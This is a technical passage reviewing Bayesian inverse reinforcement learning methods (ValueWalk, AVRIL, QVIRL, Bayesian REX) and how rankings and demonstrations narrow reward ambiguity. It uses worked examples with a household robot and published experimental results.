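Choi and Kim avoid some planning by storing each optimal policy with its feasible reward set. If a new candidate reward function falls within a stored set, the program can reuse that policy. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead split the observations into groups, so that a much simpler reward function can explain each group. Bayesian REX uses rankings to avoid planning, since it can compute the return of a recorded run by summing the rewards.

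Bajgar and colleagues avoid planning by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes action values and works out which rewards they imply:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

If an action has a value of 5, the best action in the next state has a value of 6, and γ is 0.9, then the immediate reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. Computing values from rewards requires planning rather than one line of arithmetic, because each state's value depends on the value of the state after it.

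With 144 states, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample, about 320 times less than PolicyWalk. Part of the speedup comes from a better sampler, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant but plausible points. PolicyWalk with the same kind of sampler took 18 seconds, so avoiding the planning step made sampling about 24 times faster again. The two methods produced matching posteriors on the nine-square grid. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft.

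Variational inference is faster because it doesn't sample. It starts with a convenient family of distributions, such as the normals, and adjusts their parameters until one of them is as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to Bayesian IRL in a method called AVRIL. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for each reward, and another gives a single estimate of the action values. A penalty keeps their outputs consistent. AVRIL trains both networks once, using only recorded behaviour.

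They tested AVRIL on hospital records by having it predict whether doctors would put an intensive-care patient on a ventilator and whether they would also give antibiotics. It was the most accurate of the methods they compared. As one would expect, the inferred reward for ventilation rose sharply as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average.

AVRIL converges in 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. However, it uses a single estimate of the action values instead of the full range the data allow, which makes the reward distribution too narrow. On the nine-square grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL gave the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle extremely low probability. *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gui and Doshi, 2023) also uses a variational method to learn a reward function and a policy together, and reports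 expert-level performance on several familiar tasks.

### Q-based Variational IRL

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest method, QVIRL, which combines variational inference with ValueWalk's reversed calculation. QVIRL fits a distribution to the action values and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the action value. It also outputs a short list of numbers, and the more similar two state–action pairs' lists are, the more strongly their values are correlated. The correlations are necessary because adding the same amount to every action value in a state does not affect which action is chosen. The data can therefore determine the differences between values precisely while leaving the values themselves uncertain.

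The equation for the reward contains the value of the best next action, and the maximum of several normally distributed quantities isn't normally distributed. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961, which calculates the exact mean and variance of the larger of two actions' values, treats the result as normal, and then adds the remaining actions one at a time in the same way. Each reward then has a normal distribution too, and the program can calculate its mean and variance directly.

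The likelihood needs a second approximation, because the program has to average the noisy-choice formula over uncertain action values:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v_ab/π²))

Here μ_a and μ_b are the mean values of actions a and b, and v_ab is the variance of the difference between the values. Uncertainty about the gap between two actions' values reduces its effect on their probabilities. With β = 1 and a mean gap of 1, the better action has a probability of 0.73 if the gap is certain and 0.63 if its standard deviation is 3. Training raises the probability of the expert's actions and penalises reward distributions that are far from the prior.

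The test on 100 random 8-by-8 grids was the most informative, because ValueWalk could supply a nearly exact posterior for comparison. The learner received five runs of at most five steps each from an expert with β = 2. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100.

| Method | Average distance from ValueWalk's posterior | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
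|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. QVIRL does less well on unlikely outcomes. The cautious policy chosen using QVIRL had an average return of 49.7 in the worst 10% of cases under ValueWalk's posterior, compared with 62.1 for the one chosen using ValueWalk.

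In the spacecraft task and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached roughly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, although they caught up with more data. It also learned two Atari games from screen pixels, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. After 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and about seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor, while the smaller tasks took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

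These game scores show that the method can imitate an expert from images, but not that its uncertainty is right, because no reference posterior exists for problems of this size. QVIRL also needs more hand-tuning at this scale. The Atari prior compares screen images in several ways, with weights that Bajgar and colleagues set separately for each game. In continuous environments, users also have to choose how much weight to give the prior relative to the data, which Bayes' rule would otherwise fix. The method learns about rewards only where it has data, so it works best with extra recordings of what happens away from the expert's path.

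### When mistakes look like preferences

In QVIRL's main tests, the experts were programs that followed the noisy-choice model, and the learner was given their β. A person's β is unknown, and a learner that overestimates it will treat the person's mistakes as preferences.

Suppose the robot's owner has a β of 1 and picks run A, which includes a spill. With the correct β, the robot calculates that this choice is only 1.6 times as likely if the owner is indifferent to spills (weights of 1 for a cup and 0 for a spill) as it is under the true weights. If the robot assumes β = 10, the ratio rises to more than 8, because an owner that reliable would seldom accept a spill they minded.

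Bajgar and colleagues tested this kind of error by pairing experts and learners across four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best actions most accurately when the learner's β was lower than the expert's, so the expert was modelled as too noisy. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

The learner can also infer β, as in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's earlier method. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, also require the rewards to be positive and sum to 1, so that the learner can't mistake larger rewards for greater reliability. They find the noisy-choice formula awkward and hard to justify, so they offer a second method without it. This method first infers which policies the demonstrator might be following. For each candidate reward function,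 it calculates how much value those policies lose compared with the best policy, then weights the candidate by the prior probability of a loss that large. Such a prior is easier to explain to a non-specialist than a value of β, but someone still has to choose it, because the demonstrations may not distinguish a clumsy owner who hates spills from a careful one who doesn't mind them.

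## How much ambiguity does a ranking remove?

If the reward is linear, each ranked pair of runs rules out half of the possible directions of the weight vector. An owner who ranks run B above run A must have weights that give B at least as high a return. If Φ stands for a run's feature totals, this means that

w · (Φ_B − Φ_A) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. For runs A and B, this gives −w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, the same half-space as before. Ng and Russell derived the same kind of inequality from an optimal policy, but a ranked pair supplies one without any planning, and neither run has to be good.

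The owner's full ranking puts B above A and A above C, which adds the condition 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. The remaining pair, B above C, adds no further constraint because its condition is the sum of the other two.

| What the owner reveals | Directions that remain | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| B is better than A | 135° to 315° | 50% |
| B is the best of the three | 206.6° to 315° | 30% |
| B, then A, then C | 243.4° to 315° | 20% |
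| B, then A, then a run where the robot does nothing, then C | 288.4° to 315° | 7% |

The full ranking excludes the weights −0.6 and −0.8, which had made staying in the kitchen the best plan. It still allows some weights that penalise delivery. With weights of −0.3 and −0.95, the returns are −0.6 for B, −1.85 for A and −2.2 for C, which matches the ranking, but the robot still does best by staying in the kitchen. Weights that penalise delivery make up 37% of the remaining range, down from 59% when the robot had only the best run.

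The owner ranks A above a run in which the robot does nothing. The reward for three delivered cups must therefore exceed the penalty for one spill, so only positive weights for cups remain.

All of this assumes that the ranking is correct. An owner with β = 1 would put A above B 45% of the time, and a strict cut based on that mistake would discard the true weights. The noisy-choice model makes weights that contradict the ranking less probable but doesn't exclude them.

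### What the best behaviour hides

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) makes a theoretical case for rankings. Its Proposition 1 uses an environment with one decision and three actions. Action a leads to the best state (with a true reward of, say, 1), c to a harmless one (0) and b to a disastrous one (−100). The expert always picks a.

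A reward function that gives 1 to the best state and 0 to the other two explains this behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish the harmless state from the disaster. This does no damage as long as *a* leads to the best state. If the environment changes and *a* starts leading to the disaster, a robot with this reward function has no reason to switch to *c*. Ranking a run with *c* above a run with *b* fixes this problem, because the learned reward then has to be higher for the harmless state than for the disaster. But the ranking doesn't determine how bad the disaster is, since rewards of 1, 0 and −0.01 produce the same order.

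The example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). Castro writes in a preamble that a conference rejected the paper in 2011, and that he put it online almost unchanged years later, after Brown asked how to cite the proposition. He adds that he wouldn't submit it for review in its current form. This history is more of a concern for the experiments than for the proof, which is short enough to check by hand.

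Castro and colleagues tested their method on a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows were better than odd ones, though the optimal policy didn't show this. They gave the method four ranks of behaviour: the optimal policy, one that moved right along even rows, one that moved right along odd rows, and one that moved left along odd rows. The learned reward favoured even rows, and the resulting policy did at least 20% better than one from Abbeel and Ng's method, which was given only the optimal policy. The test favoured their method because the lower-ranked policies showed the difference between even and odd rows that was missing from the optimal policy.

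In their Proposition 2, Brown and colleagues generalise this point. They define reward ambiguity as the volume of the feasible reward set, limiting the weight vector's length to 1 to keep the volume finite. Knowing that a policy is optimal gives one half-space constraint for each alternative policy. A total ranking of all policies gives the same constraints, plus one for every pair of non-optimal policies. Extra constraints can't enlarge the feasible set, so the ranking leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy does.

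The proof is sound, but it compares a complete ranking of every possible policy with complete knowledge of the best one. In practice, people usually have to choose between a few ranked runs and a few good demonstrations, and the proposition doesn't cover that choice.

### How fast the cuts add up

Brown and colleagues also estimate how many ranked pairs are enough. According to their Corollary 1, removing x% of the wrong reward functions takes

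k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random half-spaces. That comes to 3.3 for 90% and 6.6 for 99%.

To derive this, they imagine a long but finite list of wrong weight vectors and a much longer list of possible ranked pairs. Each pair eliminates about half of the wrong vectors. They also assume that no wrong vector is harder to eliminate than any other. Each random pair then halves what is left of the list, so a fraction 1/2ᵏ remains after k pairs.

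The even spread is a weak assumption because weights close to the true ones give almost every pair the same ranking. Suppose there are two features and the boundary of each cut is equally likely to lie in any direction. A cut eliminates a weight vector 90° from the true one half the time, but one 9° away only one time in twenty. A vector at an angle of θ degrees remains after k cuts with probability (1 − θ/180)ᵏ. Averaged over all angles, the fraction of the circle that remains is 1/(k + 1), not 1/2ᵏ. On average, 9 cuts remove 90% of the circle and 99 cuts remove 99%.

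Halving is a better approximation when there are many features, because most directions are then nearly at right angles to the true weights. Progress still slows once only similar weights remain, but this matters less because similar weights usually lead to similar behaviour.

The cuts made by real pairs aren't random either. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample half-spaces at random in practice, and their D-REX algorithm instead uses noise to vary the runs. If every recorded run trades cups against spills at about the same rate, the cuts nearly coincide and extra pairs remove little ambiguity.

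The pairs in a full ranking are also not all independent. Twelve ranked runs contain 66 pairs, but feature differences add up along the list, so the 11 pairs of neighbours imply the rest and there are at most 11 independent constraints. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) describes the geometry, in which the boundaries for all the pairs divide the space into cells, each corresponding to one ranking. With two features, 66 lines through the centre divide the circle into at most 132 sectors. A ranking of twelve runs therefore leaves at least 1/132 of the circle on average, or about 0.8%, whereas 66 halvings would leave almost nothing.

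*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) covers a related problem, in which a person ranks items by their distance from an ideal point. In d dimensions, the number of possible rankings of n items grows only about as fast as n²ᵈ. The paper's counting formula gives 1,992 possible rankings for twelve items in a plane, out of 479 million conceivable orders. Once a few comparisons are known, most of the others can be inferred.

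### Taxi drivers in three ranks

Castro and colleagues tried ranked behaviour on the much larger problem of where an empty taxi should go to find its next passenger. They used a year of GPS records from 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou. They ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, on weekdays in a single month, and picked ten drivers for each of three ranks. The ranking required no human judges, and unlike the declared skill levels in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, it didn't require anyone to state how far each driver was from optimal.

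Their method looks for weights that rank the drivers correctly by their average feature totals and make the gaps between neighbouring ranks as wide as possible. It allows some drivers to be misplaced, with a penalty. The road network had 2,203 segments with two directions each, so there were 4,406 weights to find. This was too many for their computers, so they split the city into areas with at most 130 features and solved each one separately.

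The learned reward was high around the airport, even though the best drivers didn't go there often. The highest-value areas included bus stations and hospitals. Mountain roads scored low, as did the city centre, which fits an earlier finding that successful drivers often avoid its traffic. These results are plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether drivers who followed the map found passengers sooner.

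A ranking of 30 drivers also can't determine 130 weights. The differences between 30 sets of feature totals span at most 29 dimensions, so the weights of the largest areas could change in at least 101 directions without affecting any comparison. Castro and colleagues call their approach inherently unambiguous because it always returns the same weights for the same data. But the wide-gap rule selects those weights from a large feasible set, so their uniqueness isn't evidence that they are right.

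### A few demonstrations or many comparisons?

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare rankings directly with other feedback. They assume a teacher who makes no mistakes, so that every kind of feedback turns into half-spaces:

- A comparison ranks any two trajectories.
- A demonstration ranks an optimal trajectory above every alternative from the same starting state.
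- A correction ranks an improved trajectory above the robot's own attempt from the same starting state.
- An emergency stop ranks staying put from that moment on above what the robot was about to do.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the least ambiguity, because a teacher who can rank any two trajectories can supply every pair that the other kinds of feedback contain. To conclude that the feasible set is strictly smaller, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison doesn't follow from the other feedback. This assumption is reasonable, since optimal demonstrations often don't determine which of two poor trajectories is better, but it is close to assuming the strict part of the result. In their example, a small grid with two features, corrections left the next smallest set, followed by demonstrations and then emergency stops.

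When feedback is limited, demonstrations remove more ambiguity than comparisons. In the same grid, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each kind, repeated this 100 times, and measured how much of the disc of possible weights remained. At every amount, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge because it shows that the chosen action was at least as good as each alternative in every state it visited, while a comparison supplies just one half-space.

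After 15 or 20 comparisons, the comparisons did nearly as well as the demonstrations, but the demonstrations stayed ahead in all the measurements. Larian and colleagues describe this as a crossover, though comparisons did better only in the unlimited case.

The result depends on the demonstrations being optimal. Treating a clumsy demonstration as optimal would introduce many false half-space constraints at once. A ranking of clumsy runs is still correct if the person judges them well. Counting pieces of feedback also ignores effort, since watching two recordings may be much easier than performing the task.

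### Feedback from several environments

No amount of feedback from one environment can determine a weight that never makes a difference there, such as the weight on disturbing the sleeping dog when every possible run passes it once. But in a house with a way around the dog, weights of −0.5 and +0.5 favour different routes.

Larian and colleagues prove this in general. They consider two environments, where the second has a feature difference between possible runs that is not a linear combination of the differences in the first. Part of this new difference is then at right angles to all the old ones. Adding a multiple of that part to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple can reverse a comparison in the second.

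The layout can also matter when no direction is missing entirely. Larian and colleagues generated 200 random 2-by-3 grids, each with two features and a random end square, and computed the feasible set from all the optimal demonstrations in each grid. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of weights, while others left a much larger region.

They therefore propose an algorithm for choosing what to show a learner, called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). It works in three stages:

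1. List every distinct half-space that any available feedback could produce in any of the training environments.
2. Choose the environment that offers the most half-spaces from the list, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, choose individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

The HSCOT experiments used two kinds of simulated world, with 50 layouts of each. Ten layouts were kept out of the teaching for a final test. One kind of world was a grid of 6 by 6 squares. The other contained lava, with true reward weights of −8 for standing on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. The comparison method chose the same number of pieces of feedback at random. The whole procedure was repeated ten times.

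In the grid world, the policies learned with HSCOT lost nothing on the unseen layouts compared with the optimal policies, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. In the lava world, they lost almost nothing. Random feedback did worse in every case. HSCOT also needed slightly fewer environments:

| Feedback | Grid world: HSCOT | Grid world: random | Lava world: HSCOT | Lava world: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
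| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Larian and colleagues also report that HSCOT covered every half-space on the list while random feedback covered only a small fraction. But HSCOT doesn't stop until it has covered them all, so the performance on unseen layouts is better evidence.

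In the lava world, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons because the stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava. Two randomly chosen runs seldom differed in whether they touched it, so ranking them gave little information about the largest weight. Someone collecting rankings should therefore look for pairs that differ in ways likely to matter.

HSCOT is hard to use with real people because the teacher must already know the true weights and how every training environment works, and must never make a mistake. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

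### Changes that no ranking can detect

A ranking can also fail to rule out potential shaping, because shaping changes a run's return only through the potentials at the start and end. For a run of n steps from state s₀ to state sₙ, Skalse and colleagues give the change as γⁿh(sₙ) − h(s₀), where h is the potential. If two runs share their start, end and length, both returns change by the same amount and their order stays the same. Without discounting, γⁿ is 1, so this holds even if the runs differ in length.

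Comparing runs that end in different places can reveal shaping. In the earlier two-step example, the original rewards were 0 and 1, the shaped rewards were 1.8 and −1, and the exit had a reward of 0.7. Suppose a person compares a clip of just the first step with a clip of the exit. The exit is better under the original rewards (0.7 versus 0), but the first step is better under the shaped rewards (1.8 versus 0.7).

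This only works if the person judges the clip by the rewards in it. Someone who considers what the first step leads to would value the clip at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and prefer it to the exit, even with the original rewards. The learner would then treat that preference as evidence for the shaped rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work by Knox and colleagues on a model in which people judge behaviour by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available. Comparisons identify rewards better under that model than under one in which people add up the rewards in a clip.

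A ranking also gives no information about a constant added to the reward at every step when all the runs have the same length. If one run has ten steps and another has twenty, an extra 0.1 per step adds 1 to the first run's total and 2 to the second's, which can reverse their order. The learner then has some evidence about the constant, but only if the person cares about length in this way.

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons reveal in a fixed environment. Apart from the rewards for transitions that can't occur or that no run can reach, the results are as follows:

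| What the person compares | Noisy choices with a known β | Choices without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible stretches of behaviour | Every reward | The order of the rewards and which are zero; in some environments, everything except scale |
| Complete runs from the usual starting states | Everything except shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Shaping of this kind and scale remain open, and possibly more |

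Noisy comparisons of short stretches can reveal every reward because they can include comparisons between a single step and an empty stretch, whose return is zero. If β = 1 and the person prefers the step 73% of the time, its reward is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. It's hard to imagine asking anyone to compare a step with nothing, but comparing longer stretches can provide similar information.

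As with demonstrations, how often someone makes mistakes can show how far apart two rewards are. In the environment with actions a, b and c, someone who never errs gives the same ranking whether the disaster is worth −100 or −0.01. A noisy person with β = 1 would almost never prefer the disaster to the harmless state if the disaster were worth −100, but would do so nearly half the time if it were worth −0.01.

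How bad the disaster is matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot can choose between the harmless state and a gamble with equal chances of the best state and the disaster. The gamble is worth −49.5 if the disaster is worth −100, but 0.495 if it is worth −0.01. Skalse and colleagues conclude that choices without mistakes don't always provide enough information to find an optimal policy, while noisy comparisons do. If the person ranks gambles over complete runs, those rankings also determine the reward up to scale and the same kind of shaping as before.

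This advantage requires that the person's mistakes follow the formula and that the person judge every pair often enough to give reliable frequencies. A ranked list contains each pair only once, so the learner can estimate the size of a gap only indirectly, by finding rewards that explain many different pairs together.

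## How is a distribution over rewards computed from ranked demonstrations?

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the method of Brown and colleagues, turns a ranking into samples from a posterior over reward functions. It uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which for a linear reward with weights w is

P(ranking | w) = Π 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · (Φⱼ − Φᵢ)))

where the product covers every pair in which run j ranks above run i, and Φ again stands for a run's feature totals.

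Evaluating this formula takes no planning because both demonstrations in a ranked pair are already recorded, whereas standard Bayesian IRL compares the expert's actions with hypothetical alternatives. The learner doesn't need a model of the environment until it has to produce a policy.

### The robot's ranking

The household robot's owner ranks run B above run A and run A above run C. With β = 1, the owner's true weights and the weights that penalise both spills and delivered cups explain this ranking as follows:

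| Ranked pair | Probability with weights 0.6, −0.8 (true) | Probability with weights −0.71, −0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| B above A | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A above C | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| B above C | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.436 | 0.178 |

When the robot saw only that the owner chose B, the wrong weights explained the choice slightly better than the true ones. The ranking instead favours the true weights by 2.45 to 1, mostly because it places A above C. Someone who disliked deliveries as much as spills would usually prefer C, which had fewer of the two in total.

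If every direction of the weight vector was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that the owner dislikes spills rises from 79% after the single choice to 90%, and the probability that the owner dislikes delivered cups falls from 51% to 33%. The average weights are 0.25 for a cup and −0.64 for a spill. With these weights, the reward is 0.51 for run B, 0.12 for run A and 0 for staying in the kitchen, so the robot delivers two cups without spilling. The most probable weights, 0.23 and −0.97, lead to the same plan.

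### How the sampler moves

Like PolicyWalk, Bayesian REX draws its samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Train a neural network that converts each state into k numbers, which serve as the features, and then freeze it.
2. Pass every recorded run through the network once and store its feature totals.
3. Start from a random weight vector of length 1.
4. Add a little Gaussian noise to every weight, and divide by the length of the result so that the proposed vector also has length 1.
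5. Compute the prior times the likelihood for the proposal from the stored totals. Divide it by the same product for the current weights, and use this ratio to accept or reject the proposal, as in PolicyWalk.
6. Record the current weights, whether or not they have changed, and return to step 4.

For example, the robot's sampler might be at the true weights, 0.6 and −0.8. Adding noise of 0.3 and 0.125 gives 0.9 and −0.675, and dividing by the vector's length, 1.125, gives a proposal of 0.8 and −0.6. Under the proposed weights, run A is worth 1.8, run B 1.6 and run C −0.4. This puts A above B, which contradicts one of the three pairs, and the probability of that pair drops from 0.55 to 0.45. The other two pairs swap probabilities, so their product stays the same. The acceptance ratio is 0.45/0.55, which is e^−0.2 or 0.82, so the sampler usually accepts the proposal.

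With β = 50, the ratio would be e^−10, and the sampler would accept this proposal about once in 22,000 attempts. The ranking would then restrict the reward almost as strictly as the half-spaces for a person who never errs. With β = 1, contradicting the ranking of two similar runs hardly lowers a reward's probability.

The right value of β depends on the units of the features and the length of the runs, because the formula uses only β times the difference in returns. Brown and colleagues used β = 1 for Atari games, where a return sums the rewards of a thousand or more steps. For two partly trained players of Beam Rider, a shooting game, the inferred returns average 17.1 and 22.7. With β = 1, a person would be expected to rank the weaker player lower 99.6% of the time. The same β gives the robot's owner only a 55% chance of ranking B above A, so a value copied from one problem may not suit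 another. It would be safer to show people some pairs twice and choose a β that matches how often they contradict themselves.

### What freezing the network saves

If a neural network represented the reward directly and the sampler changed all its parameters, each proposal would alter the reward of every recorded state. With m runs of T steps each, the program would have to pass mT states through the network for every proposal. If one pass takes |R| calculations, N proposals would take on the order of mTN|R| calculations.

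When only the final weights w change, the return of a run is w · Φ, and the program can compute the feature totals Φ once, in advance, with mT passes through the network. Each proposal then needs only k multiplications for each of the m runs, so the total computation is on the order of mT|R| + mkN.

With 12 runs of 1,000 steps each, 64 features and 100,000 proposals, the program would make 1.2 billion passes through the network without freezing. With freezing, it makes 12,000 passes, then 768 multiplications per proposal, or about 77 million across all proposals. One pass through the network that Brown and colleagues used takes about five million multiplications, so the 12,000 passes account for almost all the remaining computation. The total falls by a factor of roughly 100,000.

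Brown and colleagues report that generating 100,000 samples took about 5 minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics card to generate one sample, because each sample requires training a game-playing agent. The laptop time is for 66 ranked pairs, which is every pair among twelve runs. Brown's dissertation gives the same time for 144 pairs, which is more than twelve runs can form.

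The comparison leaves out training the features beforehand and training an agent on the inferred reward afterwards. Bayesian REX still needs reinforcement learning to produce a policy, but only once per policy instead of once per sample.

The 100,000 samples are also far from independent. In most of the games, the noise added to each weight was about 0.005, while a typical weight was about 0.125, since the squares of the 64 weights add up to 1. If the ranking left all directions equally plausible, the sampler would accept every proposal. The weight vector would then need about 1,300 steps to turn most of the way from its starting direction, and 200,000 steps would be worth about 80 independent samples. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 steps and kept every 20th one after that, but in this case neighbouring kept samples would still have a correlation of 0.98. An informative ranking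 narrows the range of directions the sampler has to explore, but it also makes the sampler reject more proposals. Even 80 samples in ten minutes would be much faster than one in ten hours, but 80 are too few to estimate rare outcomes reliably.

Brown and colleagues list rapid exploration of the posterior as one of their assumptions. Brown and Niekum (2019) checked it for an earlier version of the method in a workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. They plotted three randomly chosen weights for the game Breakout, and the weights appeared to move quickly through their range. But that version scaled the weights so that their absolute values added up to 1, which made a typical one of its 65 weights about 0.015. The noise was 0.005 in both versions, which is a third of a typical weight in the earlier version but 4% in the later one. The plots therefore come from a sampler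 that took much larger steps relative to its weights.

### Learning features from the screen

The robot's two features came from a person, but for Atari games the network had to find features in the screen images. Its input is a stack of four successive grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes movement visible, and its output is 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues trained it on five tasks at once:

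- Work out which action the player took between two successive states. This makes the features describe whatever the player controls.
- Predict the features of later states from the current features and actions, which requires information about short-term changes.
- Estimate how many steps separate two states from the same run, which requires information about long-term progress.
- Reconstruct the original images from the features, so that the network doesn't discard everything the other tasks ignore.
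- Predict which of two clips comes from the higher-ranked run. This task comes from T-REX, the forerunner that learns a single reward function.

The first four tasks are self-supervised, so the correct answers come from the recordings. In every task except reconstruction, only one layer of the network separates the features from the answer. This encourages features that are useful in a weighted sum, the only way the sampler can combine them. The training data were 60,000 pairs of clips, usually 50 to 100 steps long, cut from the same twelve runs that the sampler used later.

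The ranking task mattered most. Brown and colleagues trained the features with and without it, sampled reward functions, and trained agents on the results. Without the ranking task, the better of the two agents for each game scored 180 in Beam Rider, less than the average demonstration, and 0 in Enduro. With the ranking task alone, the best scores were 4,276 and 479. With all five tasks, they rose to 5,870 and 488. But in Space Invaders, the best score was higher with the ranking task alone (1,482) than with all five (1,119).

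Bayesian REX therefore uses the ranking twice, first to shape the features and then as if it were new evidence about the weights. Features selected for reproducing a ranking will naturally seem to explain it well. The posterior also describes uncertainty about the 64 weights only, as if the features were certain, so it is likely to be too narrow even if the network has learned the right features.

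### Where the prior takes over

Twelve ranked runs provide at most 11 independent constraints on a vector of 64 weights. In at least 53 directions, the samples therefore reflect only the prior and the vector's fixed length.

Brown and colleagues describe a prior that treats all directions as equally plausible, except that the return of the lowest-ranked run can't be negative. They added this restriction so that reinforcement learning would work well on the inferred rewards. It probably helps because an agent that loses reward at every step does best by ending the game quickly.

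Their printed formula differs from this description. It gives a weight vector a log-probability of 0 if exp(βw · Φ₁) < 0, where Φ₁ holds the feature totals of the lowest-ranked run, and −∞ otherwise. An exponential is never negative, so this formula would reject every reward function. Brown's dissertation repeats the formula. The condition matching the description is w · Φ₁ ≥ 0, and the published results would be impossible if the program had followed the printed version.

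Brown and colleagues consider the restriction harmless because, they argue, affine transformations of the reward (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant) don't change the likelihood, so the prior "simply shifts the range of learned returns". But multiplying the rewards does change the likelihood, because it has the same effect as multiplying β by the same number. Doubling the robot's true weights raises the likelihood of the owner's ranking from 0.436 to 0.581. This matters little in practice, since the sampler keeps the weight vector at length 1.

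The added constant is more of a problem because it cancels out only between runs of equal length, and in many Atari games better players survive longer. Two of the Beam Rider players lasted 1,373 and 2,965 steps on average. An extra reward of 0.01 per step would widen the gap between their returns by about 16 and, with β = 1, multiply the odds of ranking the longer run higher by about eight million. Rewards for survival alone can therefore explain a ranking very well, and a prior that requires even the worst run to have a non-negative return makes such rewards even more likely.

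Some of the inferred rewards favoured survival. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several ways, and Brown and colleagues computed each game's average return across the posterior. A game spent hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored no points and lasted 938 steps, and its average return was 83.0. A game spent shooting only the aliens in two of the columns scored 315 points and lasted 728 steps, but its average return was 56.2. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the shooting game correctly ranked higher, with an average return of 34.6 compared with 32.4 for hiding.

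For the household robot, a prior with this restriction would exclude the owner's true weights, which give run C a return of −1.0. It would also exclude every other pair of weights that fits the full ranking. The robot has no feature that could raise all the returns by a constant, so requiring the worst run to have a non-negative return is a substantive assumption about what the owner wants.

### Counting every pair as separate evidence

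The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs, which is appropriate when the person judged each pair independently. But a program often extracts the pairs from a single ranked list, in which case they overlap.

In the robot example, B above A and A above C favour the true weights by 1.8 to 1. Adding B above C raises this to 2.45 to 1, although that pair follows from the other two. Some increase is justified, because the owner could have made a mistake about any of the three runs. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of whole lists, the person makes a noisy choice of the best run and then another from the rest. This model gives odds of 2.4 to 1, so the shortcut of counting every pair makes hardly any difference with three runs.

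With twelve runs the error can be enormous. A reward function that depends only on disturbing the sleeping dog, which every run passes once, gives all twelve runs the same return. Every order is then equally likely, so any particular order has a probability of 1 in 479 million. Multiplying the 66 pair probabilities, each one half, instead gives about 1 in 74 billion billion, which is about 150 billion times too small. This reward function should have a low probability, but the same error affects more reasonable candidates to a lesser degree and makes the posterior too concentrated.

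The number comes out so low because the product also assigns probability to combinations of answers that no ranked list could produce. Separate judgements can form a circle, such as B above A, A above C and C above B, which is impossible in a list. Most combinations of 66 answers contain such a circle.

Overlapping pairs also exaggerate mistakes. If a person inattentively ranks the best of twelve runs last, they reverse 11 pairs, and the formula counts 11 separate errors. A lower β would reduce the effect, but no single β corrects it for every candidate reward. Fitting the formula to rankings from real people would show how serious the problem is. Brown and colleagues' main experiments couldn't show this because they took the rankings directly from the true rewards or game scores.

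### Tests in small grids

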